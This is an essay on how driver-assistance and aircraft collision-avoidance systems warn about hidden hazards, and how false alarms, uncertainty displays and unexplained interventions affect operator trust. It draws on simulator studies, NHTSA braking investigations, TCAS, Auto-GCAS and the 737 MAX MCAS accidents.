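By the end, the two groups differed significantly on 6 of 18 statements about the system, when about one would be expected by chance. Drivers with the display were more aware that the program could not recognise motorcycles or objects that were not vehicles. Trust in the system did not differ significantly between the groups, and drivers with the display did not intervene any faster. Some said they had been looking at the display when the danger appeared. With so few drivers, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

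The experiment also illustrates how a display can be accurate without being faithful to how the car makes decisions. The recognition program ran on a separate notebook computer, while the simulator's main computer controlled the car using the distance and direction to the vehicle in front. A box around a truck in the next lane meant only that the program had recognised it, so drivers who thought the boxes showed what the car would brake for or avoid would have been wrong.

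A display that draws boxes around the objects a camera detects could do harm when the hazard is hidden. It would show no box for a cyclist behind a van, so a driver who had learned to rely on the boxes would have good reason to think the braking was a mistake. The display would also need to show objects reported by radio or radar, with a different outline to show that the camera has not detected them.

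### How to show doubt

If the car has not yet identified the object, the display should show that. "Object ahead, type unknown" is honest, but "ahead" again points to the car in front. "Hidden object, type unknown" is better, and the earlier street example suggests that it loses little. In that example, "hidden cyclist" raised the probability of a cyclist to 63%. Suppose the driver thinks a system error is twice as likely to produce the vaguer message, and all the other assumptions stay the same. The probability of an error is then 27%, but the probability that something is hidden there is still 55%, so most of the increase comes from the word "hidden".

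An explanation should separate doubt about what an object is from doubt about whether it exists. A driver should let the car brake for an unidentified object, much as for a cyclist, but has more reason to question the braking if the car is unsure that anything is there. A single confidence bar would combine the two kinds of doubt.

Drivers seem to use information about the automation's uncertainty, though the evidence is mixed. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) summarises two experiments. In one, a simple symbol with human features increased situation awareness and trust. In the other, by Helldin and colleagues, abstract bars led drivers to take control sooner but trust the automation less. Lower trust is appropriate if the system really was less reliable at the time. The paper also cites a warning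 that abstract displays can obscure the source of the uncertainty. A driver who sees a low bar cannot tell whether the problem is fog, a worn lane marking or something behind a van.

Omeiza and colleagues cite further experiments by Kunze and colleagues. In one, an animated heartbeat that showed several levels of uncertainty helped operators adjust their trust. In another, a display at the edge of vision reduced operators' workload and helped them take over control more effectively.

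The clearest benefits therefore concern takeovers, where uncertainty is a reason for the driver to act. When the car is already braking for something hidden, the same display could encourage the driver to press the accelerator. Until someone tests this, a cautious design would show "type unknown" during the braking and omit any confidence level. The later explanation could be just as exact about what the car had not identified: "The car braked for a moving object behind the van. It did not identify the object."

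## When a correct warning looks false

A warning can include the real reason for it and still appear wrong. If the cyclist behind the van stops or turns back, the driver sees what looks like an empty street, just as after a false alarm. A driver who experiences this often enough may stop responding to the warnings.

### What the driver sees over many warnings

Serious hazards are rare, so even a good system can give more false alarms than correct warnings. As an invented example, suppose there is a hazard on one in 1,000 occasions, such as passing a parked van, and that the system detects 95% of hazards and gives a false alarm on 0.2% of the occasions without one. Over 100,000 occasions there would be 100 hazards, and the system would warn of 95 of them. It would also give about 200 false alarms (0.002 × 99,900), so only about 32% of its warnings would be correct.

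Now suppose half of the real hazards never come into view.

| What happened | Warnings | Share of all warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazard, and the driver sees it | 47.5 | 16% |
| Real hazard, but the driver never sees it | 47.5 | 16% |
| No hazard | 199.8 | 68% |

The driver sees a reason for only 16% of the warnings. The other 84% look false, although about one in five of them is correct.

Eliminating false alarms would not fully solve this. The driver would then see a reason for only half of the warnings, and could reasonably conclude that the other half were false.

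Even a driver who thinks that only 16% of warnings are correct should slow down for each one, because slowing delays the trip by a few seconds and hitting a cyclist could kill them. But people tend to respond less to a warning after it has repeatedly seemed wrong, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

### Alarms that drivers can understand

Drivers might lose trust in warnings because they rarely need them or because they cannot tell what caused them. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) separated these two explanations. In a simulator, 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 drove through a town for about 27 minutes and encountered 17 events. Five were dangerous, such as a parked car pulling out into the driver's path. The other 12 began similarly but proved harmless.

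The drivers were in four groups of 16. The first group received warnings only for the five dangerous events. The second also received warnings for the 12 harmless events. These were unnecessary alarms, meaning that the driver did not need them but could see what had caused them. The third group received the five warnings for dangerous events plus 12 others, given 100 m before or after the harmless events so that they seemed to come at random. The fourth group received no warnings. In both imperfect systems, 29% of the warnings were for a real danger, close to the 32% in the invented example.

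Drivers rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 with the accurate system and 2.5 with false alarms. During the dangerous events, drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. Those who had received false alarms slowed down less and swerved more, much like drivers with no warnings.

The two imperfect systems were wrong equally often, so the difference must come from whether drivers could see a cause. The effect on safety is less clear, because collisions were rare in every group and the type of system made no significant difference in the final event, when a parked car pulled out very suddenly.

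Warnings were also far more frequent than on real roads. Lees and Lee cite a field test with about one warning and 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. Drivers who tolerate unnecessary alarms for half an hour may find them annoying after a year. Kass, in *Unnecessary alarms*, reports that such alarms made up about half of all forward collision alarms in studies of everyday driving.

Lees and Lee classify alarms by whether the designer intended them, whether the driver can understand them and whether they are useful. This gives eight types, five of which apply to the van.

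| Type of alarm | Can the driver understand it? | Is it useful? | At the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | Yes | The cyclist rides out |
| Unnecessary | Yes | No | The cyclist waits in plain view |
| Incomprehensible | No | Yes | The cyclist would have ridden out, but hears the car braking and stays behind the van |
| Unappreciated | No | No | The cyclist was going to stop behind the van anyway |
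| False | No | No | Nobody is there |

The last three look the same to the driver. An incomprehensible warning prevents a crash and so removes the evidence that it was correct. Lees and Lee suggest that drivers may ignore incomprehensible alarms, depending on how much they trust the system, and that unappreciated alarms reduce trust. They tested neither type, although these two matter most for hidden hazards.

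### False alarms about hidden road users

Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016), in *Cooperative warning systems*, came closer by testing warnings about road users whom the driver could not yet see. In a simulator, each of 80 drivers faced 12 conflicts in which parked cars or oncoming traffic hid a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vehicle. The warnings appeared on a head-up display that showed the situation and the direction of the other road user. Half of the drivers who received warnings also heard a quiet tone.

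Some drivers had a system that was always right. For others, eight extra warnings reduced its reliability to 60%. These were either false, with nobody there, or unnecessary, with someone such as a pedestrian waiting at the roadside. Twenty drivers received no warnings, and the other groups had ten drivers each.

The researchers counted a near miss whenever the driver came within one second of reaching the other road user. Without warnings, this happened in 78% of the conflicts.

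| Near misses | Picture and tone | Picture only |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 12% | 6% |
| 60% correct, with false alarms | 19% | 9% |
| 60% correct, with unnecessary alarms | 1% | 16% |

With the tone, false alarms significantly increased near misses compared with the perfect system. Drivers who had received false alarms also braked 0.13 seconds later than the average for the three groups with the tone, which is about 1.8 m of travel at 50 km/h. Drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked 0.14 seconds earlier than that average. With the picture alone, reliability had no significant effect on near misses or braking time.

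All the groups with warnings, even the one with the worst system, braked about a second earlier than the drivers without any. This is encouraging for designers of radio-based warnings, because a review by Wickens and Dixon, which Naujoks and colleagues cite, had concluded that warning systems stop being useful when their reliability falls below about 70%.

The differences between the systems are less certain. With ten drivers in each group, one or two unusual people could strongly affect the results, and the analysis of near misses appears to treat each driver's 12 conflicts as independent. An earlier study by Cotté and colleagues also found that unnecessary alarms reduced compliance, as false alarms did.

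In every conflict, the hidden road user eventually appeared, so drivers always saw the reason for a correct warning. The experiment included no correct warnings about people who stayed hidden. But if eight real cyclists had stayed behind the parked cars during the false alarms, the drivers would have seen the same empty road, and there is no reason to expect them to have reacted differently. The false-alarm results are therefore the best available estimate of how correct but unconfirmed warnings affect drivers.

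The ratings suggest how drivers might judge such a system. On a five-point scale, drivers rated the perfect system 4.75 for reliability, the one with unnecessary alarms 3.35 and the one with false alarms 2.65. Their willingness to use them in everyday driving did not differ significantly among the three systems.

A loss of trust may also last. *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* (Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, 2002) tested eight drivers in six trials with correct warnings about a braking car ahead, then three with false alarms, then six more with correct warnings. During the false alarms, trust fell and drivers reacted more slowly to the warning, and neither measure returned to its earlier level in the last six trials. The sample was tiny, and with no comparison group, tiredness could explain some of the slower reactions. But these drivers could see the car ahead brake after each correct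 warning. A driver warned of hidden hazards would have fewer chances to regain trust.

### When drivers depend on silence

Drivers can respond to a warning system in two ways, which researchers call compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting on an alarm. Reliance is trusting the system to warn of danger, and so relaxing when there is no alarm. False alarms mainly threaten compliance, while a system that never seems to miss anything may encourage too much reliance.

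Lees and Lee found a possible sign of the second problem. Among drivers without a distracting task, those with the accurate system released the accelerator later in dangerous events than those with no system. They may have been waiting for the alarm.

In a second experiment by Abe and colleagues, with nine drivers, the system failed to warn them in three trials. The drivers then braked later than they did when they had no warning system. Most of those who had trusted the system highly showed long delays, while those who had trusted it less showed shorter ones.

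How much a driver can safely infer from silence depends on what share of hazards the system can detect. In the invented example, there is a hazard on 1 in 1,000 occasions overall but on only about 1 in 20,000 silent occasions, so silence is good evidence that the road is clear. But if the hazards are all hidden cyclists and only a tenth of them carry transmitters, the system detects 9.5% of them, and there is a cyclist on about 1 in 1,100 silent occasions. The driver can then infer almost nothing from silence, even though it sounds the same in both cases.

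Inagaki distinguishes overtrust, mistakenly judging a system to be trustworthy, from overreliance, mistakenly deciding to depend on it as a result. He describes three forms of overtrust. Drivers may assume that a system that has handled everything so far will handle whatever comes next. They may think they can use it safely without knowing how it works. Or they may assume it must have a good reason for doing something they don't understand.

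The last kind of driver accepts every unexplained intervention, and so does not catch the machine's errors. This driver would let the car stop for a stray reflection even with a lorry close behind.

Inagaki gives the example of a roadside system that alerts drivers to cars hidden behind buildings on a crossing road. A driver who hears no alert may be confident that nobody is coming. Inagaki's argument that drivers gain little by relying on emergency braking does not apply here, because a driver who stops slowing down at blind corners saves a few seconds at each one. The driver may do this many times before meeting a car that the system has missed. Drivers given directional beeps at simulated crossings went faster, though they kept about the same time gap to other cars.

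Designers who try to solve the cry-wolf problem by increasing drivers' trust in the system could also make drivers more likely to assume they are safe when it gives no warning. Drivers need to believe the warnings without making that assumption.

### Unexpected braking on real roads

A writer for Autocar describes a Kia EV9 that braked to a standstill in a town centre, with a lorry approaching and another car about to stop at a side road. He guessed that the EV9 had reacted to the two vehicles together, but he had no way to find out. He pressed the accelerator, drove away, and later went back on foot to photograph the junction.

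In January 2025, the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, stepped up an investigation covering an estimated 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport cars (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). It had 475 reports of possible unwanted emergency braking, including three involving an alleged crash. Drivers reported "no apparent obstruction" in their path. A larger investigation covers the Honda CR-V and Accord, for which NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints, including 31 involving an alleged crash and 50 involving an alleged injury.

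Honda argued in both cases that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. Many customers said dealers could not reproduce the problem or had told them it was normal. As of early December 2026, neither investigation appears to have led to a recall or been closed.

NHTSA closed its investigation of unexpected braking in Tesla cars on 29 June 2026, and its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints. The investigation covered nearly 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) attributes the braking to cruise control and other driver-assistance functions, not emergency braking. Cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph at motorway speeds. Tesla updated the software in 2022, and reports fell to 45 in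 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA concluded that the risk was low.

In May 2026 Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles because a fault in the camera software could make the cars brake too early. Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026) cites 376 reports, including four of crashes in which a following vehicle rear-ended the Hyundai. The remedy is a software update.

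None of the ten investigations that NHTSA opened between 23 October and 19 November 2026 is about unexpected braking.

These records establish that unexpected braking is a real problem but, like the Norwegian survey of phantom braking, they cannot show whether a real object triggered it. A dealer's failure to reproduce the braking cannot show this either, because a passing cyclist and a random software error would both be absent from the dealer's test drive.

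Hidden hazards probably explain few of these complaints. The Tesla cars relied increasingly on cameras alone, and cameras cannot see through vans or buildings. A driver might still have overlooked something in plain view, or the car might have reacted to a harmless object such as a vehicle in the next lane. Investigators would need the car's record of what it detected, along with the camera images, to distinguish these cases from a complete error.

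The number of complaints is also an unreliable measure of how often cars brake unexpectedly. Complaints about Teslas rose after the company removed radar from its cars in 2021, which might suggest a technical cause, but they also rose after news of a recall for phantom braking. Publicity may have led drivers to report braking they would otherwise have ignored. The later fall could reflect better software, drivers getting used to the braking, or both.

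### Letting the driver find out afterwards

The most direct way to confirm a warning is to show the driver the hazard as soon as it becomes visible. When the driver doesn't see it unaided, the car could use a side or rear camera to find the cyclist after passing the van, and show a picture once the driver has stopped. In the invented example, revealing half of the hazards that now stay out of sight would raise the share of warnings that the driver sees confirmed from 16% to 24%.

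The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Both simulator experiments found benefits when drivers could see a cause for an alarm, but neither tested a display that pointed the cause out afterwards.

If the car's cameras never see the cyclist, the car could keep a log or replay the event on a map, which could show that a bicycle approached from behind the van and stopped 3 m short of the road. But a replay of a wrong position report would look just as convincing. A picture from another vehicle or a second report from roadside equipment would be better evidence because it would not depend on the first report being right.

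*Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* recommends storing V2X warnings in the car's event data recorder for crash investigators to use. Investigators currently ignore warnings when they estimate how fast a driver should have reacted, because they cannot prove whether the driver received one. The study did not test whether access to such a record would change drivers' trust. The closest tested remedy is the spoken reason that Matsuo and colleagues gave after takeover requests. It improved drivers' understanding of the system's limits, but it concerned fog and curves that the drivers could see.

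A car could also tell the driver when a warning was probably false. For example, after passing the van, it may have a clear view of the place where it had detected a cyclist and find nobody there. Reporting such errors would make the remaining unexplained warnings more believable, even though it might seem likely to reduce trust.

In the invented example, 247 of the 295 warnings have no visible reason, and only 19% of those are correct. Suppose the car detects 80% of its false alarms and tells the driver they were false, and never withdraws a correct warning. About 40 false alarms and 47.5 correct warnings then remain unexplained, so an unexplained warning now has a 54% chance of being correct.

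Assuming that the car never withdraws a correct warning is optimistic. A cyclist may have turned back before the car could see behind the van. If the car then apologised, it would teach the driver to ignore correct warnings. It should admit an error only when it has evidence of one, such as a reflection it has since identified, and otherwise tell the driver that it could not confirm the report.

Admitting a false alarm and explaining its cause could make it easier to understand. Lees and Lee describe alarms that the designer did not intend but the driver can understand, such as those set off by roadside objects. They suggest these may help drivers learn how the system works, but may also damage its credibility. Their experiment did not include such alarms, so it cannot show which effect would be stronger.

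### Fewer false alarms, more missed hazards

A designer can also reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the system warns. The cost is that it misses more real hazards. Signal detection theory, the standard way to describe this trade-off, treats the system as giving each occasion a danger score and warning when the score exceeds a threshold. If the scores for hazards and for safe occasions follow bell curves of equal width, detecting 95% of hazards with 0.2% false alarms puts the centres of the two curves 4.52 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold then has these effects:

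| False-alarm rate | Hazards missed | Warnings that are correct | Warnings the driver sees confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5% | 32% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 48% | 24% |
| 0.05% | 11% | 64% | 32% |
| 0.02% | 16% | 81% | 40% |

Raising the warning threshold enough to cut false alarms to a tenth of their original number more than triples the number of missed hazards. The warnings become much more accurate, but the driver still sees a reason for fewer than half of them, because half of the real hazards stay hidden at any threshold. At the highest threshold, a replay that confirmed every correct warning would raise the share of warnings the driver sees a reason for from 40% to 81%, so a higher threshold and a replay work best together.

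Missed hazards can also damage trust. Abe and colleagues found that missing alarms reduced trust more than false alarms did, but their drivers saw the car ahead brake without a warning. A driver who passes a cyclist hidden behind a van never learns that the system missed the cyclist, so trust may stay intact even when the system performs badly.

Jones (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, explains that the earlier a warning comes, the more likely it is to result from a sensor error or a danger that then disappears. Large, Harvey and colleagues describe the same problem in pedestrian alerts in *Exploring the Relationship between False Alarms and Driver Acceptance*. The two extra seconds of warning that helped drivers in the earlier simulator experiments would therefore come with more false alarms on real roads.

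Carmakers already adjust these thresholds. *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026) reports that Hyundai described its camera software as "conservatively tuned" to detect impending crashes, which suggests that the software favoured braking too early over too late. Software updates at Hyundai and Tesla aim to reduce unwanted braking, but a fall in complaints does not show whether the cars now miss more real hazards, because drivers don't complain to the regulator about hazards that neither they nor the car noticed.

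If a system varies the urgency of its warnings, its designers don't have to choose a single threshold. The best-tested example here is the picture shown without a tone in the experiment by Naujoks and colleagues. False alarms did not significantly reduce compliance with it. Naujoks and colleagues suggest that drivers forgive a quiet warning more easily, or that a false picture on the windscreen disrupts them little because they can read it without looking away from the road. They also cite earlier studies in which graded warnings reduced the cry-wolf effect. But drivers braked about 0.1 seconds later with the picture alone, and then braked harder to compensate.

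A graded system could show only an icon for a single uncertain report of a cyclist, and add a warning tone when a second report agrees or a collision becomes likely. The icon would still be wrong fairly often, but the driver would only have to glance at it, and would have less reason to ignore the tone.

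## How aviation handles commands whose cause is out of sight

Airliners already use a graded warning of this kind, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). It first points out another aircraft and then, if the danger grows, orders the pilot to climb or descend. The pilot must obey even if the other aircraft is out of sight. Aviation relies on rules and training to make pilots follow the command, instead of explaining it.

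The table compares TCAS with three other aircraft systems. The last row describes software on the Boeing 737 MAX as it worked before two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

| System | Input | Action | What the crew learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Radio replies from other aircraft | Orders a climb or descent | The command, and a symbol for the other aircraft |
| Terrain warning | Position, height and a terrain map | Orders the pilot to pull up | A spoken warning about terrain |
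| Automatic ground-collision avoidance | Position, terrain map and aircraft performance | Rolls the wings level and pulls up | Two arrows that close before it acts |
| MCAS on the 737 MAX | One sensor of the angle to the airflow | Pushes the nose down | Nothing |

### A command without a reason

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders on nearby aircraft. The time a reply takes gives the distance, and the reply contains the altitude. The first stage of a warning, the traffic advisory, typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft are closest, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol on a small display becomes an amber circle. Pilots should look for the aircraft and get ready, but must not manoeuvre.

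If the danger persists, the system issues a resolution advisory, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point of approach. The voice now gives a command such as "Climb, climb", the symbol turns into a red square, and an instrument shows which vertical speeds to fly and which to avoid. The pilot should start to respond within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if the command later reverses or becomes stronger.

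The command states an action because the pilot could not safely work it out from the reason. If both aircraft have the system, the first to choose a direction transmits a restriction, such as "do not pass above", and the other chooses the opposite direction. A pilot who knew only that an aircraft was approaching from the left could not tell whether it was about to climb or descend.

TCAS would also be poor at showing pilots where the other aircraft is. The bearing on its display can be wrong by up to 30 degrees, the width of one hour on a clock face. At 5 nautical miles, an error that large puts the symbol about 2.6 nautical miles from the aircraft's true position. EUROCONTROL therefore forbids pilots to manoeuvre on the basis of the display alone, and warns that they may match a symbol to the wrong aircraft.

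### The aircraft in the window may be the wrong one

Pilots sometimes disregard a resolution advisory because they think they can see the other aircraft and will miss it. EUROCONTROL says a pilot has little chance of telling, in the time available, whether the aircraft in view is the one that triggered the advisory. A driver makes the same mistake when the car brakes for a hidden cyclist and the driver thinks it braked for a visible car.

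Even a pilot who has found the right aircraft can misjudge what it is doing. EUROCONTROL (2022) describes a case in which a Boeing 747 was climbing towards a BAe 146. TCAS ordered the 747 to descend and the BAe 146 to climb. The BAe 146's pilot could see the 747, but its nose was still pointing up, which made its descent hard to see. The pilot also had wrong traffic information. The pilot decided to descend below the 747, and the two aircraft kept getting closer.

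The rules require pilots to follow the command immediately, whatever they see, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. But EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, found that crews could read some aircraft manuals as permission to disregard a command because of what they see.

Pilots also comply less often than the rules require. EUROCONTROL used radar recordings to assess initial commands that required a response and lasted at least eight seconds. After eight seconds, pilots were following 55% of them correctly. In the other 45% of cases, the response was too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction, so many of those pilots were trying to obey. Radar also measures responses less accurately than an aircraft's own recorder. Even so, years of training and a strict rule have not made pilots obey reliably.

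One reason may be that many commands seem unnecessary. Most occur within 2,000 feet of the altitude where an aircraft is about to level off. TCAS has no information about the autopilot's planned level-off, so it projects that a fast climb will continue into the path of the aircraft above. In Europe, more than two-thirds of commands come while the aircraft are still as far apart as air traffic control requires. The pilot cannot tell at the time whether a command is necessary, but must follow it.

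Airbus has tackled both problems through automation. One function makes the aircraft climb or descend more gently as it approaches its chosen altitude, which prevents many unnecessary commands. Another lets the autopilot carry out the command. By September 2021, airlines were using it on about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft. The system then intervenes instead of only warning the pilots, but they have already heard "Traffic, traffic" and can follow the manoeuvre on their instruments.

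### Two commands at once over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at about 36,000 feet. The German accident bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) reconstructs the last minute from the aircraft's recorders.

| Time before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
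|---|---|---|
| 50 s | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 s | Controller begins ordering a fast descent | |
| 36 s | Crew starts down; TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot soon obeys |
| 33 s | Copilot points out the climb command | |
| 29 s | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 s | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 s | | Crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
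| 8 s | TCAS orders a faster climb | |

The Tupolev's crew had discussed the Boeing's symbol on the display for well over a minute, and the pilot flying had the aircraft in sight before the first alert. When the copilot pointed out the climb command, the instructor in charge replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then said the Boeing was at two o'clock, to their right, when it was at ten o'clock, to their left. BFU thinks the instructor searched the wrong side while the copilot kept the Boeing in view.

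Seeing the other aircraft gave the crews little help. The aircraft were closing at about 365 m/s and were 13 km apart when TCAS issued its commands. At that distance a 47-metre aircraft spans at most 0.2 degrees, and five seconds before the collision only about 1.5 degrees. At night the crews could see only lights, which barely moved across the window because the aircraft were on a collision course.

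BFU suggests several possible reasons for the instructor's choice, including that he trusted controllers more than TCAS or did not know that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite command. The investigators assume that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The controller, working alone at two workstations with a faulty telephone system, did not know that TCAS had issued any command.

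A trigger cue would probably have done little here, because the crew had already found the right aircraft. They did not know that TCAS had told them to climb because it had just told the Boeing to descend. A message such as "Climb, other aircraft descending" might have made the conflict between the two orders obvious, but it would have taken longer to hear, and it would have been false if the Boeing's pilot had ignored TCAS.

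The crew's documents did not settle the conflict either. The Tupolev's operating manual described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command. The pilots had attended a TCAS course but had never practised using it in a simulator. The BFU listed the incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

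The Tupolev's crew disagreed about whether to follow TCAS or the controller. Under the current rule, pilots must follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, and tell the controller "Unable, TCAS RA". Once they report the TCAS command, the controller must stop trying to change their path. Some countries also display the command on the controller's screen, but it can arrive several seconds late and may have changed by then.

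### Terrain warnings

Only the ground can trigger a terrain warning, so its cause is simpler. The system compares the aircraft's position and height with a map, or measures its height with a radio altimeter, and tells the crew to pull up. This warning takes priority over TCAS, so the crew does not have to choose between them. TCAS stops issuing commands during a terrain warning and for 10 seconds afterwards.

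This arrangement has become a weakness as interference with satellite navigation has spread. The EUROCONTROL guide reports that false satellite signals can cause terrain warnings in an aircraft cruising high above any mountain. The crew may be able to tell from the altimeter that such a warning is false, but TCAS gives no commands about other aircraft while the warning lasts.

### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

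Fighter pilots can lose track of which way is up, or black out in a hard turn. An unconscious pilot can't use a warning or an explanation, so the US Air Force has fitted many of its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system called Auto-GCAS. The system predicts the aircraft's path over a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level at the last moment and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot, who can also override the system or switch it off.

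In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about what made them trust the system. The most important factor was that it did not intervene when they didn't need it to.

To decide when an automatic recovery should start, the designers had pilots fly towards the ground under different conditions, pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort, and rate how anxious they had felt. The results gave them a "nuisance budget", the time between when a recovery stops feeling premature and the last moment it can still clear the ground. If that time is 1.5 seconds, the system can start the recovery at any point within it without annoying the pilot or letting the aircraft hit the ground.

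The pilots also valued being able to anticipate the manoeuvre. Two arrow-shaped marks on the head-up display move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point where the system will act. They show the pilot that the pull-up is coming and roughly when, but almost nothing about the terrain. The manoeuvre was familiar because pilots learn to recover in the same way.

These findings come from interviews with people who had seen the system tested thoroughly. No group of pilots flew without the marks, so the study cannot show how much trust the marks added. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots could use the marks to fly closer to the ground, much as drivers may speed up when a display shows no traffic.

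The system has saved lives. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved since late 2014, including a student who passed out and regained consciousness as the aircraft recovered. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both totals appear to be several years old. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

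Counting saves still requires judging what would have happened without the intervention. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving F-22s, which have a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin was sure of only one. Experts can disagree about whether an intervention was necessary even when they have flight recordings, so a driver without recordings can hardly be expected to know.

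More air forces want Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy plans to install it on two aircraft types, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that Israel will soon install it on F-16s. Taiwan asked for faster installation after losing an F-16V on a night flight on 6 January 2026, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The pilot had reported a computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude.

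### MCAS and the explanations the pilots had

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, also moved the controls by itself, but the crew had no sign that it existed, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The original version used only one sensor at a time.

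Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee found in its 2019 report that the sensor on the captain's side read about 21 degrees too high. From take-off, the false reading made the captain's control column shake, the usual warning that the wings are about to lose lift. The instruments also showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small.

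The pilots had several better-known explanations to consider:

- Faulty airspeed readings would explain the disagreeing instruments, and the first officer was looking for that checklist.
- An approaching stall would explain the shaking column.
- The speed trim system, which routinely moves the stabiliser after take-off, would explain why the trim wheels beside the pilots were turning.
- A runaway stabiliser would explain the nose going down, but pilots expected one to move continuously. MCAS stopped when the pilot pressed the trim switch and started again five seconds after the pilot released it.

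None of these covered everything. The pilots had not learned that the true cause was possible, so its starting probability, in the terms of the earlier street example, was zero.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous evening. They cut the electric power to the stabiliser and landed safely. They told the airline that the speed trim system was running in the wrong direction, and the maintenance log entry left out the shaking column and the use of the cut-out switches. Engineers worked on other equipment and returned the aircraft to service. Cutting the power had saved the first crew's flight even though they misidentified the cause, but the next crew received no useful warning.

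Knowing the cause was not always enough either. By the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, Boeing had told airlines about the fault. Ethiopian investigators reported that the crew used the cut-out switches but could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. The crew then restored electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the stabiliser movement alone, without the shaking control column and other alerts that a failed sensor would cause. The movement was much easier to recognise without them. In the version regulators approved in 2020, MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time the aircraft's nose rises too high. Pilots now also train for an MCAS failure in a simulator.

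### What carries over to the road

Pilots learn in advance what TCAS detects, how it chooses a direction and how to respond, so the two-word command only has to remind them of what they already know. Aviation's success therefore does not show that explanations are unnecessary. A driver who has never heard that a car can receive reports of hidden cyclists has no such knowledge to draw on, and is more like the Lion Air crew than like a pilot responding to TCAS.

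Experience alone would not teach drivers how to respond to commands whose cause they cannot see. In core European airspace, EUROCONTROL found one resolution advisory per 7,250 flight hours, so a pilot flying 700 hours a year would get one about every ten years. Pilots are prepared because they practise in simulators and get the milder traffic advisory about once in 14 short or medium-haul flights. Drivers could get a similar introduction from a short demonstration when they first use the car, followed by quiet icons in ordinary traffic, though the icons would have to be right often enough for drivers to keep taking them seriously.

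A rule that operators must never override the system would be harder to transfer from aviation to emergency braking in cars. An unnecessary TCAS command usually moves an aircraft a few hundred feet from its assigned altitude, and TCAS can take several other aircraft into account at once. Unnecessary braking on a motorway may put a car in front of a lorry that cannot stop. Pilots also have at least 15 seconds in most cases, compared with less than two for the partial brake at the crossing. The driver therefore has no time to consult a rule, but also has little time to find a good reason to break one.

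The nuisance budget works better for visible hazards than for hidden ones. A carmaker can measure how late drivers brake for a stopped car and make the system wait until then. A driver who cannot see a cyclist has no point at which they would brake, so any automatic braking will feel premature. F-16 pilots may also be unaware of the ground just before their system acts, but afterwards they know what it was avoiding, because it responds to only one kind of danger. A car brakes for many kinds, with the same pedal feel and often the same chime, so its message has to identify the hazard.

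Reporting may be the hardest part of aviation's approach to replace for drivers. Pilots report TCAS commands that take them off their assigned path, and investigators can compare the aircraft's recordings with radar to decide whether a command was correct. The airline can then retrain the pilot or correct a fault. Drivers have no such system. Recording what triggered a car's intervention would help, but someone other than the driver would also have to examine the record.

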